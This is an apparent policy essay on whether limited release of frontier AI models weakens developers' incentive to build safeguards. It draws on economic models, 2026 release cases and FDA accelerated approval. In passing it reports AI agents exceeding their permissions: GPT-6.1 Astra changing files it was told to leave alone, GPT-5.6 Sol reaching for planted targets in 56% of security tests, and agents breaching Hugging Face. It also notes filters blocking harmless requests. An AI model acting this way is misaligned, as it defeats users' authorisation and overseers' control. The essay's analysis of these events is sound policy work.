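One solution is for someone other than the developer to set the standard. Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes or a standards body, not developers, to administer the access tiers they propose. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) argues that the internal judgement of a model's creators should not be the only control on technology that can find thousands of exploitable flaws. It calls for independent auditing and for funding to give academic and civil-society researchers access.

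An outside body that cannot be persuaded to lower the standard would eliminate the option worth 35. The developer would then stay limited, because that gains it 40 while meeting the standard gains it 30. The incentive problem is therefore most serious when someone enforces the standard for general release but lets the limited release continue indefinitely. A regulator that wants limited release to lead to general release has to set conditions for both.

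### Quality and safety

A developer in limited release still has customers to please, so it has more reason to improve quality than to prevent misuse. Suppose that 20 of the 70 would pay for better quality and 50 for safeguards against misuse, and that the better model would make the limited release worth 65 instead of 40. The developer has three main choices:

- If it does no further work, it gains 40.
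- If it improves only the quality and stays limited, it gains 65 − 20 = 45.
- If it does all the work and moves to general release, it gains 30.

The developer therefore improves the quality but leaves out the safeguards. At the start, general release would have brought in 60 more at a cost of 70, a shortfall of 10. After the quality improvement, it would bring in only 35 more and still cost 50, a shortfall of 15. The developer now has less incentive to finish, even though it has done part of the work.

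Vetted customers have little reason to ask for better filters on a public version they don't use, but some safety problems affect them directly. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and telling them what work it had done. A firm whose AI agent changes files it was told to leave alone has good reason to complain, so a limited release could help a developer find and fix this kind of fault.

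But customers' preferences can also have the opposite effect. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A customer sees right away that an agent has finished a difficult job, but may not notice for weeks that it exceeded its permissions to do so. Customer pressure alone could therefore favour a persistent model over one that stays within its limits.

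Misuse by strangers is the risk that a limited release gives the developer the least incentive to address and the least information about, because vetting keeps out most of the people who would attempt it. The developer can partly make up for this by paying trusted testers to attack the safeguards planned for the public version. Their reports would lower the cost of the work required for general release, even though no paying customer had asked for that work.

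## What economic models of limited release show

Economists and computer scientists have built fuller models of limited release than the comparison of V, c and T. A model can settle whether limited access weakens the incentive to meet the release standard only if the developer in it can choose how safe to make its AI system and can keep a limited release going when that is more profitable. No model in five recent papers includes both choices. The models are still useful for deciding how many people to admit to a trial, how long a head start to give defenders, who should pay for harm, and which company in a supply chain should have to meet a safety rule.

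### How large a trial should be

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that does not know how much harm its system will do. In the first of two periods, the developer can sell the system to everyone or test it on a limited number of people. In the second, it sells the system to everyone or withdraws it. If it ran a trial, it may have learned which is better.

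In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, each user benefits from the AI system but also adds to a harm that falls on the whole population, as when social media algorithms polarise public opinion. The developer either ignores this harm or suffers only as much of it as a single household does. It also expects less harm than the rest of society does. To work out the best outcome, they imagine a planner who counts everyone's gains and losses and shares society's view of the risks.

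If the expected harm is low enough, both the developer and the planner release the system to everyone at once. If it is higher, the planner runs a trial first, but the developer does so only if its own small share of the harm outweighs the price it can charge. A developer that bears none of the harm therefore skips the trial.

A trial with μ users produces useful information with probability (μ/κ)^α. Here κ is the number of users that would make the information certain, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that makes the first few users the most informative. The best size for a trial is then

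trial size = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

up to a maximum of κ. N is the population, and Λ (lambda) is the information benefit-cost ratio. Its top half is the expected gain per person, later on, from being able to release the system if the trial goes well and withdraw it if not. Its bottom half is the expected loss from giving the system to one more person now. The ratio also rises with the weight placed on the future.

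The planner's ratio is lower than the developer's because the planner counts the harm to everyone and expects more of it. As an illustration, suppose that α is 0.5, N is 1,000 and κ is 100, and that the ratio is 0.10 for the developer and 0.05 for the planner:

- The developer wants a trial of 100 × (0.5 × 0.10 × 1,000/100)² = 25 users.
- The planner wants 100 × (0.5 × 0.05 × 1,000/100)² = 6.25 users. (The formula allows fractions of a user.)

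The developer's trial is four times as large but only twice as likely to produce information, with a 50% chance instead of 25%. If one unit is the loss the planner expects from each trial user, information is worth 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units to the planner. The small trial has an expected benefit of 12.5 units and an expected loss of 6.25, for a net gain of 6.25. The large trial's expected benefit and loss are both 25 units, so society gains nothing from it.

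The mistake in this case is exposing too many people too early, which is a different problem from staying in limited release too long.

### Why a tax on harm is not enough

Economists often recommend a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others so that its interests match society's. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a tax equal to the actual harm works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, but fails if the developer is more optimistic. Suppose a release would earn the developer 50, and the regulator expects it to cause 80 in harm while the developer expects 30. The developer releases the system because it expects to keep 20 after tax, although the regulator expects society to lose 30.

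The regulator could instead charge in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. This can lead to the right decision about the final release, since the regulator can charge nothing for a system worth releasing and take all the revenue from one that isn't. But an optimistic developer would still want too many users in the trial, because it overestimates the chance that the trial will lead to a profitable release.

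A tax could correct for this if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was. But only the developer knows that, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic if that lowered their tax. A single rate has to be set for the average developer, so it generally leads to trials of the wrong size.

In this model, a trial followed by an approval decision works. The regulator caps the trial at the number of users the planner would choose, then uses the results to decide whether to allow sales to everyone or order the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants a trial at least that large and will therefore go up to the cap. Guerreiro and colleagues call this mandatory beta testing, but the rule they analyse sets only a maximum trial size, so it wouldn't make a reluctant developer test more.

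The approval rule also works better when a developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes. If the tax cannot exceed the developer's revenue, the developer ignores any damage beyond that amount, so a tax on actual harm fails even when everyone agrees about the risks. Limits on users do not depend on the developer's ability to pay.

Taxes can come close to the approval rule only if they work the same way. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a tax that takes all the developer's revenue unless it chooses exactly the right number of users, which is in effect a limit on users.

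The argument's main weakness is its reliance on the planner's beliefs to judge every outcome. If the developer's optimism were justified, the regulator's limit would be too strict. The regulator must also know how informative trials are and avoid capture by the industry, a danger Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge. Their conclusion is therefore strongest where there is good reason to think developers underestimate a risk, and where the regulator is independent of them.

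If a release can't be reversed, the trial has no value in this model, and the regulator either allows or forbids the release. Publishing open weights fits this case, although a developer could still learn something by first hosting the system for a while.

#### What the trial cannot change

The developer in this model chooses a price and a number of users, but not how safe to make the system. A trial reveals how harmful the system is, and if the result is bad, the system is withdrawn rather than repaired. The model therefore cannot be used to determine whether a developer with a limited release would do less safety work.

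Two other assumptions keep it from addressing that question. First, every user brings the same benefit and adds the same harm, so a system worth selling to one person is worth selling to everyone, and nobody wants a lasting limited release. A system that finds software flaws fits this assumption poorly, because it may be worth giving to maintainers but not to the public. Second, a developer that chooses to run a trial expects a loss on each trial user after counting its own share of the harm, whereas the worry about incentives concerns limited releases that are profitable.

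Guerreiro and colleagues present Project Glasswing as a real example of the kind of trial they predict. But a trial among chosen firms can't reveal much about how the public would use the system.

### How long defenders should have a system first

Unlike a trial, a defensive window can be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model limited release as a game between an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and can release a new system to both sides at once, withhold it from both, or give it to the defender some number of weeks before the attacker. Until the attacker gets the new system, it uses the previous generation.

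The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from a shipped patch, and write an exploit. Each side can attempt one step a week, and better AI makes each attempt more likely to succeed. A finished exploit does damage every week the attacker uses it, though less as more people install the patch.

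Nobody has measured these weekly chances of success directly. Landolt and colleagues estimated them using five copies of the language model GPT-5.1, which played security experts such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The copies were given benchmark results and other evidence about five AI systems, and estimated how likely each system was to complete each step in a week.

A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. Adding up the average times for each step, calculated from the panel's average estimates, gives a rough idea of who wins the race over a single flaw. The figures leave out attackers who learn from the patch.

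| Who has which system | Average weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Average weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| The defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Giving Mythos Preview to both the attacker and the defender makes both faster but increases the attacker's lead from about one and a half weeks to three. If only the defender has it, the patch comes out about a week and a half before the exploit. This still doesn't prevent all the damage, because users need time to install the patch.

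The full game leads to the same conclusion. Landolt and colleagues measure the defender's welfare in units of the damage that one exploit does in a week when nobody has the patch, and subtract a small amount for the defender's work. Welfare is negative because the defender has losses but no gains. It is -13.22 if both sides have Mythos Preview and -9.47 if the attacker stays one generation behind. Progress that both sides share makes much less difference, since welfare is -13.79 if both have GPT-4o, a much weaker system.

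#### The 24-week window

For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws to repair, the laboratory's best choice is a 24-week limited-release window. This improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with simultaneous release, close to the 3.75 improvement if the attacker never caught up.

I would not use 24 weeks as a guide to policy, however.

With one flaw instead of two, the best window is only 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues warn that the conversion into calendar time is approximate and that the model identifies a good strategy, not a precise duration. They could not solve the game for more than three flaws because the calculation grows too quickly, whereas Mozilla reportedly found and repaired 271 flaws in Firefox using its early access to Mythos Preview.

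The case for having some window is stronger than the case for any particular length. When Landolt and colleagues varied the capability estimates to reflect disagreement within the panel, a window was the best choice in 80% to 95% of runs, depending on which two generations they compared. But all five panellists were the same language model, so they could all make the same error, and varying the estimates by their disagreement would not account for it.

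The results depend most on how quickly the defender can write and test patches. This suggests that paying for more testing could partly replace a longer window, which fits the earlier point that volunteer maintainers may need help with repairs more than access.

#### Why the laboratory wants a window at all

The laboratory's payoff in this game is the defender's welfare minus the cost of delaying wider release. Landolt and colleagues assume the laboratory cares about defenders rather than deriving this from its commercial interests. They had no public data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and used 0.05 a week for the main result.

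At that rate, the laboratory loses 1.2 from 24 weeks of delay but comes out 2.28 ahead, because it counts the defender's gain of 3.48 in full. If it gave no weight to the defender's welfare, it would release the system to everyone immediately. If it counted a quarter of the defender's gain, the window would be worth 0.87 to it, less than the 1.2 it would lose, although a shorter window might be worthwhile.

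The game is therefore better evidence about what a public-spirited laboratory should do than about what a commercial one will do. The laboratory in the game chooses only when to give access. It cannot make the system safer and earns nothing from defenders with early access, so the game leaves out the safety work and income that the incentive argument is about.

### Combining a window with liability

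A defensive window does little good if defenders don't use it to make repairs. Landolt and colleagues assume that the defender always plays as well as it can, but a real company may delay them if other people would bear most of the losses from a breach.

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, but the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. The staged-access window gives the bank time to work before the attack begins, and liability for harm determines how hard it works during that time.

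Gans finds that holding the bank liable for only part of the harm can be better than holding it liable for all of it, even with a window. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws soon will hurry to find one first, so the bank's extra spending can exceed the reduction in expected harm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank liable for half the harm spends 10 on defence and expected harm is 30, for a total cost of 40. A fully liable bank spends 18. If the attacker keeps its old pace, expected harm falls to 16 and the total to 34, so full liability is better. But if the attacker speeds up, expected harm falls only to 25 and the total is 43, so half liability is better.

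Even a fully liable bank, which pays the whole 43 itself, doesn't avoid this by spending less, presumably because it can't convince the attacker that it will repair its software slowly. Once the attacker is hurrying, the bank has to hurry too.

A window weakens this objection to full liability, because the attacker can't respond by using a system it doesn't have. Gans finds that a longer window calls for liability at least as high, and that a long enough window makes full liability best in the main case he studies, where the bank's initial exposure is small. But everyone else has to wait while the window is open, so a shorter window with partial liability may be best if wide access is valuable enough.

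The best policy in Gans's model can be to withhold the system, stage access to it, or release it immediately, depending on these costs and benefits. An AI advance that makes both sides better at searching makes staged access the best policy in a wider range of cases. It does not necessarily call for a longer window, so a regulator shouldn't assume that each more capable system needs a longer head start than the last.

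The liability in this model gives the bank a reason to repair its software but gives an AI developer no reason to build better safeguards. The contest is between the bank and the attacker, neither of which controls how safe the AI system is. Gans's result is a good reason to consider access and liability together, but it doesn't show that partial liability would be best for developers.

### Which company underinvests in safety

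In two other papers, the developer can choose how safe to make its system. Both concern a supply chain in which one company builds a general-purpose system and others adapt it for particular uses, such as medical screening or customer service.

#### When a weak rule makes products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies, a creator and a specialist, working on the same AI system. They agree on how to share the revenue, then the creator brings the system to some level of safety, which the specialist can raise. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

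Suppose that the companies split the revenue equally. Their profits under three different rules are then as follows:

| Rule | Safety the creator provides | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach at least 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Creator must reach at least 0.5 and specialist at least 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

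Without a rule, the creator and the specialist each add 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. If the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the creator can stop investing in safety, because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference. The specialist does so because a profit of 0.005 is still better than leaving the market. The product ends up slightly less safe than without the rule, and the creator keeps almost all the profit.

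Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version, some weak rule for the specialist will backfire in this way whenever each company gets a share of the revenue. They also find that rules can backfire when the companies choose both safety and performance.

A rule that binds both companies can leave both better off. Each would earn more if both invested more, but once the creator has invested, the specialist can increase its profit by investing less than it promised. The rule prevents this, which makes it worthwhile for the creator to invest more too. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

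The result is relevant to limited releases because developers often give early customers safety duties. If vetted customers have to supervise their own staff and run the system in a secure environment, a developer may feel less need to build safeguards into the system itself. Laufer and colleagues do not model this possibility, but it would leave the developer with more safeguards to build before a general release.

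#### When customers do not pay for all the safety they get

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition between the companies that use the system. In its example, travel agencies use chatbots that might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of these errors, and the provider benefits from preventing them only because it can charge higher fees for a safer system.

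First the provider decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and each agency can do further safety training on its own version. Finally the agencies compete for customers.

Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full value of that work. Suppose the provider charges a flat subscription, has half the bargaining power, and can apply its general safety data only partly to the agencies' tasks (0.5 on Tsoy's scale). If the agencies also do some training of their own, the provider's level of safety data is a quarter of the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. The agencies would be willing to pay for more safety as a group, but they don't arrange this because each negotiates separately.

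The agencies generally do more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer chatbot helps each of them take business from the others. But more competition does not always make products safer, because it also lowers the profits the agencies need to recover their investment.

Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy finds that minimum safety rules do not reduce investment, whether the rules apply to the provider or the agencies. He attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the negotiation probably matters too. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the companies agree on how to split the revenue before anyone invests, so the creator can leave work to the specialist without losing its share. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after investing, so it can't charge as much for a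 system that leaves the agencies more to do.

Before imposing a weak rule on the companies that adapt a system, a regulator should therefore find out whether their contracts let the provider shift the work to them at no cost to itself. In Tsoy's model, very strict rules lower profits and may drive the provider out of the market or discourage agencies from using the system.

Both papers assume that companies gain commercially from making a product safer. That gain is much less likely when a safeguard prevents misuse that harms third parties, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. We can therefore learn little from their results about the safeguards that most need a release gate.

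### Applying the models to a developer in limited release

| Economic model | Can the developer choose how safe to make the system? | Does it include limited release? |
|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | No | Yes, as a trial |
| Landolt and colleagues | No | Yes, as a defensive window |
| Gans | No | Yes, as a defensive window |
| Laufer and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Tsoy | Yes | No |

Tsoy does not model limited release, but his formula for the provider's investment suggests that limited release could reduce investment in safety. One round of safety training by the provider benefits every customer, so it is worth more to a provider with many customers. With the numbers used above, a provider with half as many agencies would have a quarter of the safety data.

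The agencies' own chatbots would not necessarily be less safe, because each agency would do more training to compensate. But that training would stay with the agency, so the provider's own system would be further from ready for everyone, as people who worry about limited release would predict.

This evidence is only suggestive, because Tsoy treats the number of agencies as fixed, while a provider that expected to open its system to everyone soon would invest with those future customers in mind. The effect should be strongest for a developer that expects its release to stay limited.

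The approval rule that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend might help with this problem, although they designed it for another one. Suppose the developer in their model can repair the system, and use the earlier numbers, where general release is worth 100, meeting the standard costs 70, and a limited release is worth 40. If the regulator ends the trial by approving or withdrawing the system, the developer can no longer keep the 40. It must choose between gaining 30 by finishing the repair and gaining nothing, so it finishes if the regulator allows enough time.

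Limiting the size of the trial could have a similar effect even without a deadline. If the limited release is worth 40 with 25 users and its value is proportional to the number of users, it is worth 10 with 6.25 users. The developer then does better by finishing the work and gaining 30. But the developer may learn less from a smaller trial, and if that raises the cost of the repair above 90, the developer will stay in limited release.

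## Evidence from AI releases and from early drug approval

If early income makes a developer less eager to prepare a model for general release, we would expect limited releases to tend to last a long time. We would also expect developers to add few safeguards between first access and general release, and to set no deadlines or miss the ones they set. If a limited release earns little, or early users make the remaining work much cheaper, we would expect limited releases to be short and end with better safeguards.

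AI companies made enough limited releases in 2026 to compare with these predictions, but too few to confirm or refute them. US drug regulation has a much longer record, because since 1992 companies have been able to sell some drugs before finishing the trials that would show whether they work.

### Limited releases in 2026

The table counts the days from first outside access until ordinary paying customers could use the model or a public version of it.

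| Model | First access | General release | Days | Safeguards and testing | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, on 9 June | 63 | Risky requests go to a weaker model, and Anthropic keeps traffic for 30 days | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 9 July | 13 | Mostly in place before the preview, with more testing during it | A US government request |
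| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 4 September in ChatGPT Plus, 8 September on Amazon's cloud | 1 to 5 | In place before first access, with advanced cyber functions held back | Time for businesses to deal with flaws |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | None | – | OpenAI shelved it and later released GPT-6.2 Astra | Failure to stay reliably within its permissions |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 | Further testing with partners | A head start for defenders |
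| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | None | – | Access only for vetted customers | Built to find and exploit flaws |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Fable 5.2, the same model with more safeguards, on 9 November | 0 | Fable keeps the cyber and biology safeguards | Fewer safeguards than the public version |

#### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview because it thought such models could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave itself 90 days to report publicly on what it had learned, but set no date for wider access. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, so the 63 days in the table end with the release of a different model. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* reports that Mythos Preview users could upgrade to Mythos 5 that day.

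This case fits poorly with the prediction of few new safeguards. Axios points out that Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, and that it released a public version less than three months later. At the launch, Anthropic warned that people could use Fable 5 to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The release therefore depended on the new safeguards.

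One of these was a rule that Anthropic would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. VKTR reports that Anthropic wanted the records to spot complex attacks and jailbreaks spread over several requests, and to reduce false alarms. The rule has a commercial cost because some regulated businesses are wary of suppliers that keep their data.

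The 63 days cover the time to launch, not to lasting availability. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* notes that Anthropic soon had to pull both new models back because of government action.

#### GPT-5.6 Sol

*OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reported that about 20 partners took part in the preview that the US government had requested. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, gave 9 July as the general release date. The next day, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the models were available in ChatGPT, in the coding tool Codex and through the API.

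Much of the safety work came before the preview. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had spent over 700,000 GPU hours, roughly equal to 1,000 graphics processors running for a month, on an automated search for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. During the preview, outside experts continued to attack the safeguards. OpenAI also wanted to check whether legitimate users could still do their normal work, because the filters sometimes paused or blocked harmless requests.

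The preview also covered two cheaper models. One of them, Terra, performed about as well as the older GPT-5.5, so new capabilities can't easily explain why OpenAI held Terra back. The 13-day delay probably had more to do with the government's process than with unfinished safety work.

#### GPT-6 Astra

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow "in the coming days". According to Notebookcheck, an OpenAI manager wrote a day after the launch that the rollout had reached ChatGPT Plus, but Plus subscribers could use Astra only in Codex and Work, an agent for longer jobs. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced general availability on Amazon's cloud service on 8 September.

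According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the first stage is meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities. A few days is far too short for that. Landolt and colleagues assumed that users take about nine weeks just to install a patch. Only the advanced cyber functions, which OpenAI held back from ordinary customers, can give defenders a useful head start.

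Looking only at the short first stage also misses the work that came before it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get at those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI was testing its own models, and it ran the tests without its production safeguards. Still, the results improved substantially in a little over two months, before any outside customer had Astra.

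#### Gemini 4 Argon

Kavukcuoglu announced on 30 September that Argon was "rolling out soon". Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that paying API customers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan would get access first. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the early access as a head start for governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications companies and other high-priority defenders.

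Google kept testing the model during the two weeks before it opened access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. The results Google then announced were mostly about usefulness. For example, its own teams' AI agents submitted over 35% more code, and engineers undid nearly a third fewer changes. These figures may help sell the model, but they don't show whether its safeguards had improved.

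The restricted tier continued when Argon became generally available. The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that Google would also admit hundreds of new partners to Fairwind, which offers vetted defenders a version with specialised cyber abilities.

#### The November releases

CNA reports that OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to everyone in its vetted tier on the same day it gave GPT-6 Cyber to the first customers in that tier. This is close to the stepwise widening that Leicht expected, except that the wider group is also limited to vetted professionals.

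OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the software that runs most of the world's servers. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI had reported 304 critical findings to the maintainers, with proposed patches. The maintainers need time to check and ship the patches, so a long restriction would be reasonable even if OpenAI were working as hard as it could on safeguards.

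Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations on the same day. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the previous version. This is an improvement for the public, but Anthropic was still limiting access to its less restricted model 216 days after it first did so with Mythos Preview.

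### Models widened quickly, but dangerous functions did not

The prediction that limited releases would last a long time was wrong for whole models. Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol each took 13 days to reach ordinary customers, and Astra took less than a week. Even the slowest case, from Mythos Preview to Fable 5, took about two months.

The prediction is more accurate for particular functions. The public could soon use Astra to write a report or review code, but OpenAI limited exploit writing to approved users. Anthropic and Google also kept their strongest cyber abilities in restricted tiers after releasing a version of the model to the public. A developer can therefore get most of the reward for general release without solving the hardest safety problem.

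This might be the neglect that the weakening argument predicts, or it might be the right policy, since nobody may know how to let the public write exploits safely. Either would lead to the same long restriction, so to tell them apart, an outsider would need to know whether the developer is still trying to make those functions safe for more people, and what progress it has made.

The record on deadlines is mixed. OpenAI met its forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, but a forecast of "coming weeks" is vague enough to meet easily. Google and Anthropic widened access without having given dates for it. The lack of a deadline is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer intends to widen access, though it leaves customers with no commitment to hold the developer to if it doesn't.

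### Prices and the reward for general release

Prices provide some evidence about how much a limited release pays. Anthropic had set prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched at $10 and $50, according to VKTR. At those lower prices, Anthropic had to sell two and a half times as many tokens to earn the same revenue, which seems easy when a company moves from dozens of customers to the public.

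By November, verified organisations paid the same list price for the restricted model, Mythos 5.2, as anyone paid for Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin. Anthropic may still win customers by offering Mythos 5.2, but the equal price gives little support to the idea that developers keep models restricted because restricted access is especially lucrative.

Google priced Argon for rapid adoption, with introductory rates of $2 and $10 that were to double at the end of November. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI credited paying users with one reset of their usage allowance for every day they waited for Astra. Compensating customers for waiting raises the company's cost of delay, which lowers T, the gain from staying limited, in the earlier comparison of V, c and T.

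These figures are all prices rather than profits, and serving the public uses computing power that a company might want for something else. Still, the prices are more consistent with the short durations in the table than with a developer in no hurry to release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that missed the standard

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, mainly because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. It released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

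This is the clearest case in the table of a developer applying a release standard against its short-term interest. OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic for business customers and raising money from investors. It had not published a pass mark for staying within scope, so if it had released the model, outsiders probably could not have shown that it had missed one.

OpenAI had other reasons for caution, however. Its agents had breached Hugging Face that summer, and another such failure would have been very damaging. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model, largely because the model respected restrictions and stayed within its authorised scope. An update that fell short in this area would have been embarrassing.

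OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so holding back the update lost it only the extra income that a better model would have earned. The same would be true of a developer with a profitable limited release. A developer that already has a product on sale loses less money by waiting, so it has less reason to hurry but also less reason to lower the standard. In this case the second effect seems to have mattered more.

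The delay was short, but it is unclear how much of it was spent repairing the fault. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The company claims that Bloomberg reports for GPT-6.2 Astra concern better slides, documents and spreadsheets, more efficient work, and a benchmark for professional tasks. A customer would also want to know how often GPT-6.2 exceeds its permissions in the tests that GPT-6.1 did badly on.

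Customers would eventually notice this fault, so the case is good evidence that a company will sometimes delay a release to meet a standard its customers care about. It is weaker evidence that a company will delay a release for safeguards against misuse.

### Few cases and hidden effort

Seven rows are too few for a reliable average, and they come from only three companies. The results also depend on which end date is used. The gap for Mythos Preview is 63 days here, but if it is measured until the public has access to all the model's abilities, it has not ended yet.

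Events outside the companies affected several release dates. Governments delayed or interrupted some releases, and a rival's launch can make a company hurry. If OpenAI opens access to a model after 13 days because a competitor is about to release one, the short wait is weak evidence of whether OpenAI had finished its safety work.

The main gap in the evidence concerns developers' effort. Outsiders can count days, but they cannot see how many engineers a developer assigned to safeguards or know how many it would have assigned under a yes-or-no rule. The 700,000 GPU hours that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 are a rare exception, but they cover only one kind of testing before the limited release began, and the weakening argument is about what a developer does afterwards.

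A fast release may also mean either that the developer finished the work quickly or that it accepted a lower standard. Counting days would reward a company that cut its testing short. Drug approval offers better evidence because a regulator rather than the company decides what counts as proof, and the trials that provide it have known dates.

### Selling a drug before the proof is complete

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires good evidence that a drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, it created a faster route called accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company can use this route if its drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, this might be how much tumours shrink.

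The company must then run confirmatory trials to find out whether patients actually benefit. The FDA can convert the approval to a regular one if they do, or withdraw it if they don't.

Early drug approval gives broader access than releasing a model to fifty firms, because any doctor can prescribe the drug. But as with a limited release, the company gets some of its reward before it has met the full standard, and in this case it gets most of it. If limited access weakens the incentive to meet the full standard anywhere, it should do so in early drug approval.

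Suppose regular approval is worth 100 to a company, accelerated approval is worth 95, and the confirmatory trial costs 20. The company nets 80 if it finishes the trial and 95 if it doesn't. If the company would lose the whole 95 when the FDA withdraws the drug for lack of proof, finishing is the better choice once the chance of withdrawal exceeds about 16%.

But if the trial has a one-in-three chance of failing and ending all sales, finishing it is worth only about 47 on average. The company then prefers finishing only if the chance of withdrawal for an unfinished trial exceeds about 51%. This is a stronger reason to delay than most AI developers have, because a drug company can't repair the drug. It can only learn whether the drug works, and may lose the product if it doesn't.

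#### How many trials ran late

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, found that 104 of the 278 drug applications granted accelerated approval since 1992 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of those 104 (34%), at least one trial had passed its original planned completion date. For most of the rest, the trials were not yet due.

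Some trials were a few months late, but four applications had trials that were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials.

The 35 late applications are about an eighth of all 278, a much smaller share than a third, but this count leaves out trials that finished late, so it understates how often companies missed their dates. Lateness also does not prove that a company was stalling, because patients who can already get a drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial in which they might receive something else. In the terms used earlier, early access can raise c, the cost of meeting the standard, while an AI developer's early users usually lower it.

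#### How many drugs proved beneficial

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed cancer drugs for more than five years after approval. They counted each use of a drug separately, since one drug may treat several cancers. Among 46 uses that the FDA approved from 2013 to 2017, the results were:

| Outcome | Number | Share |
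|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
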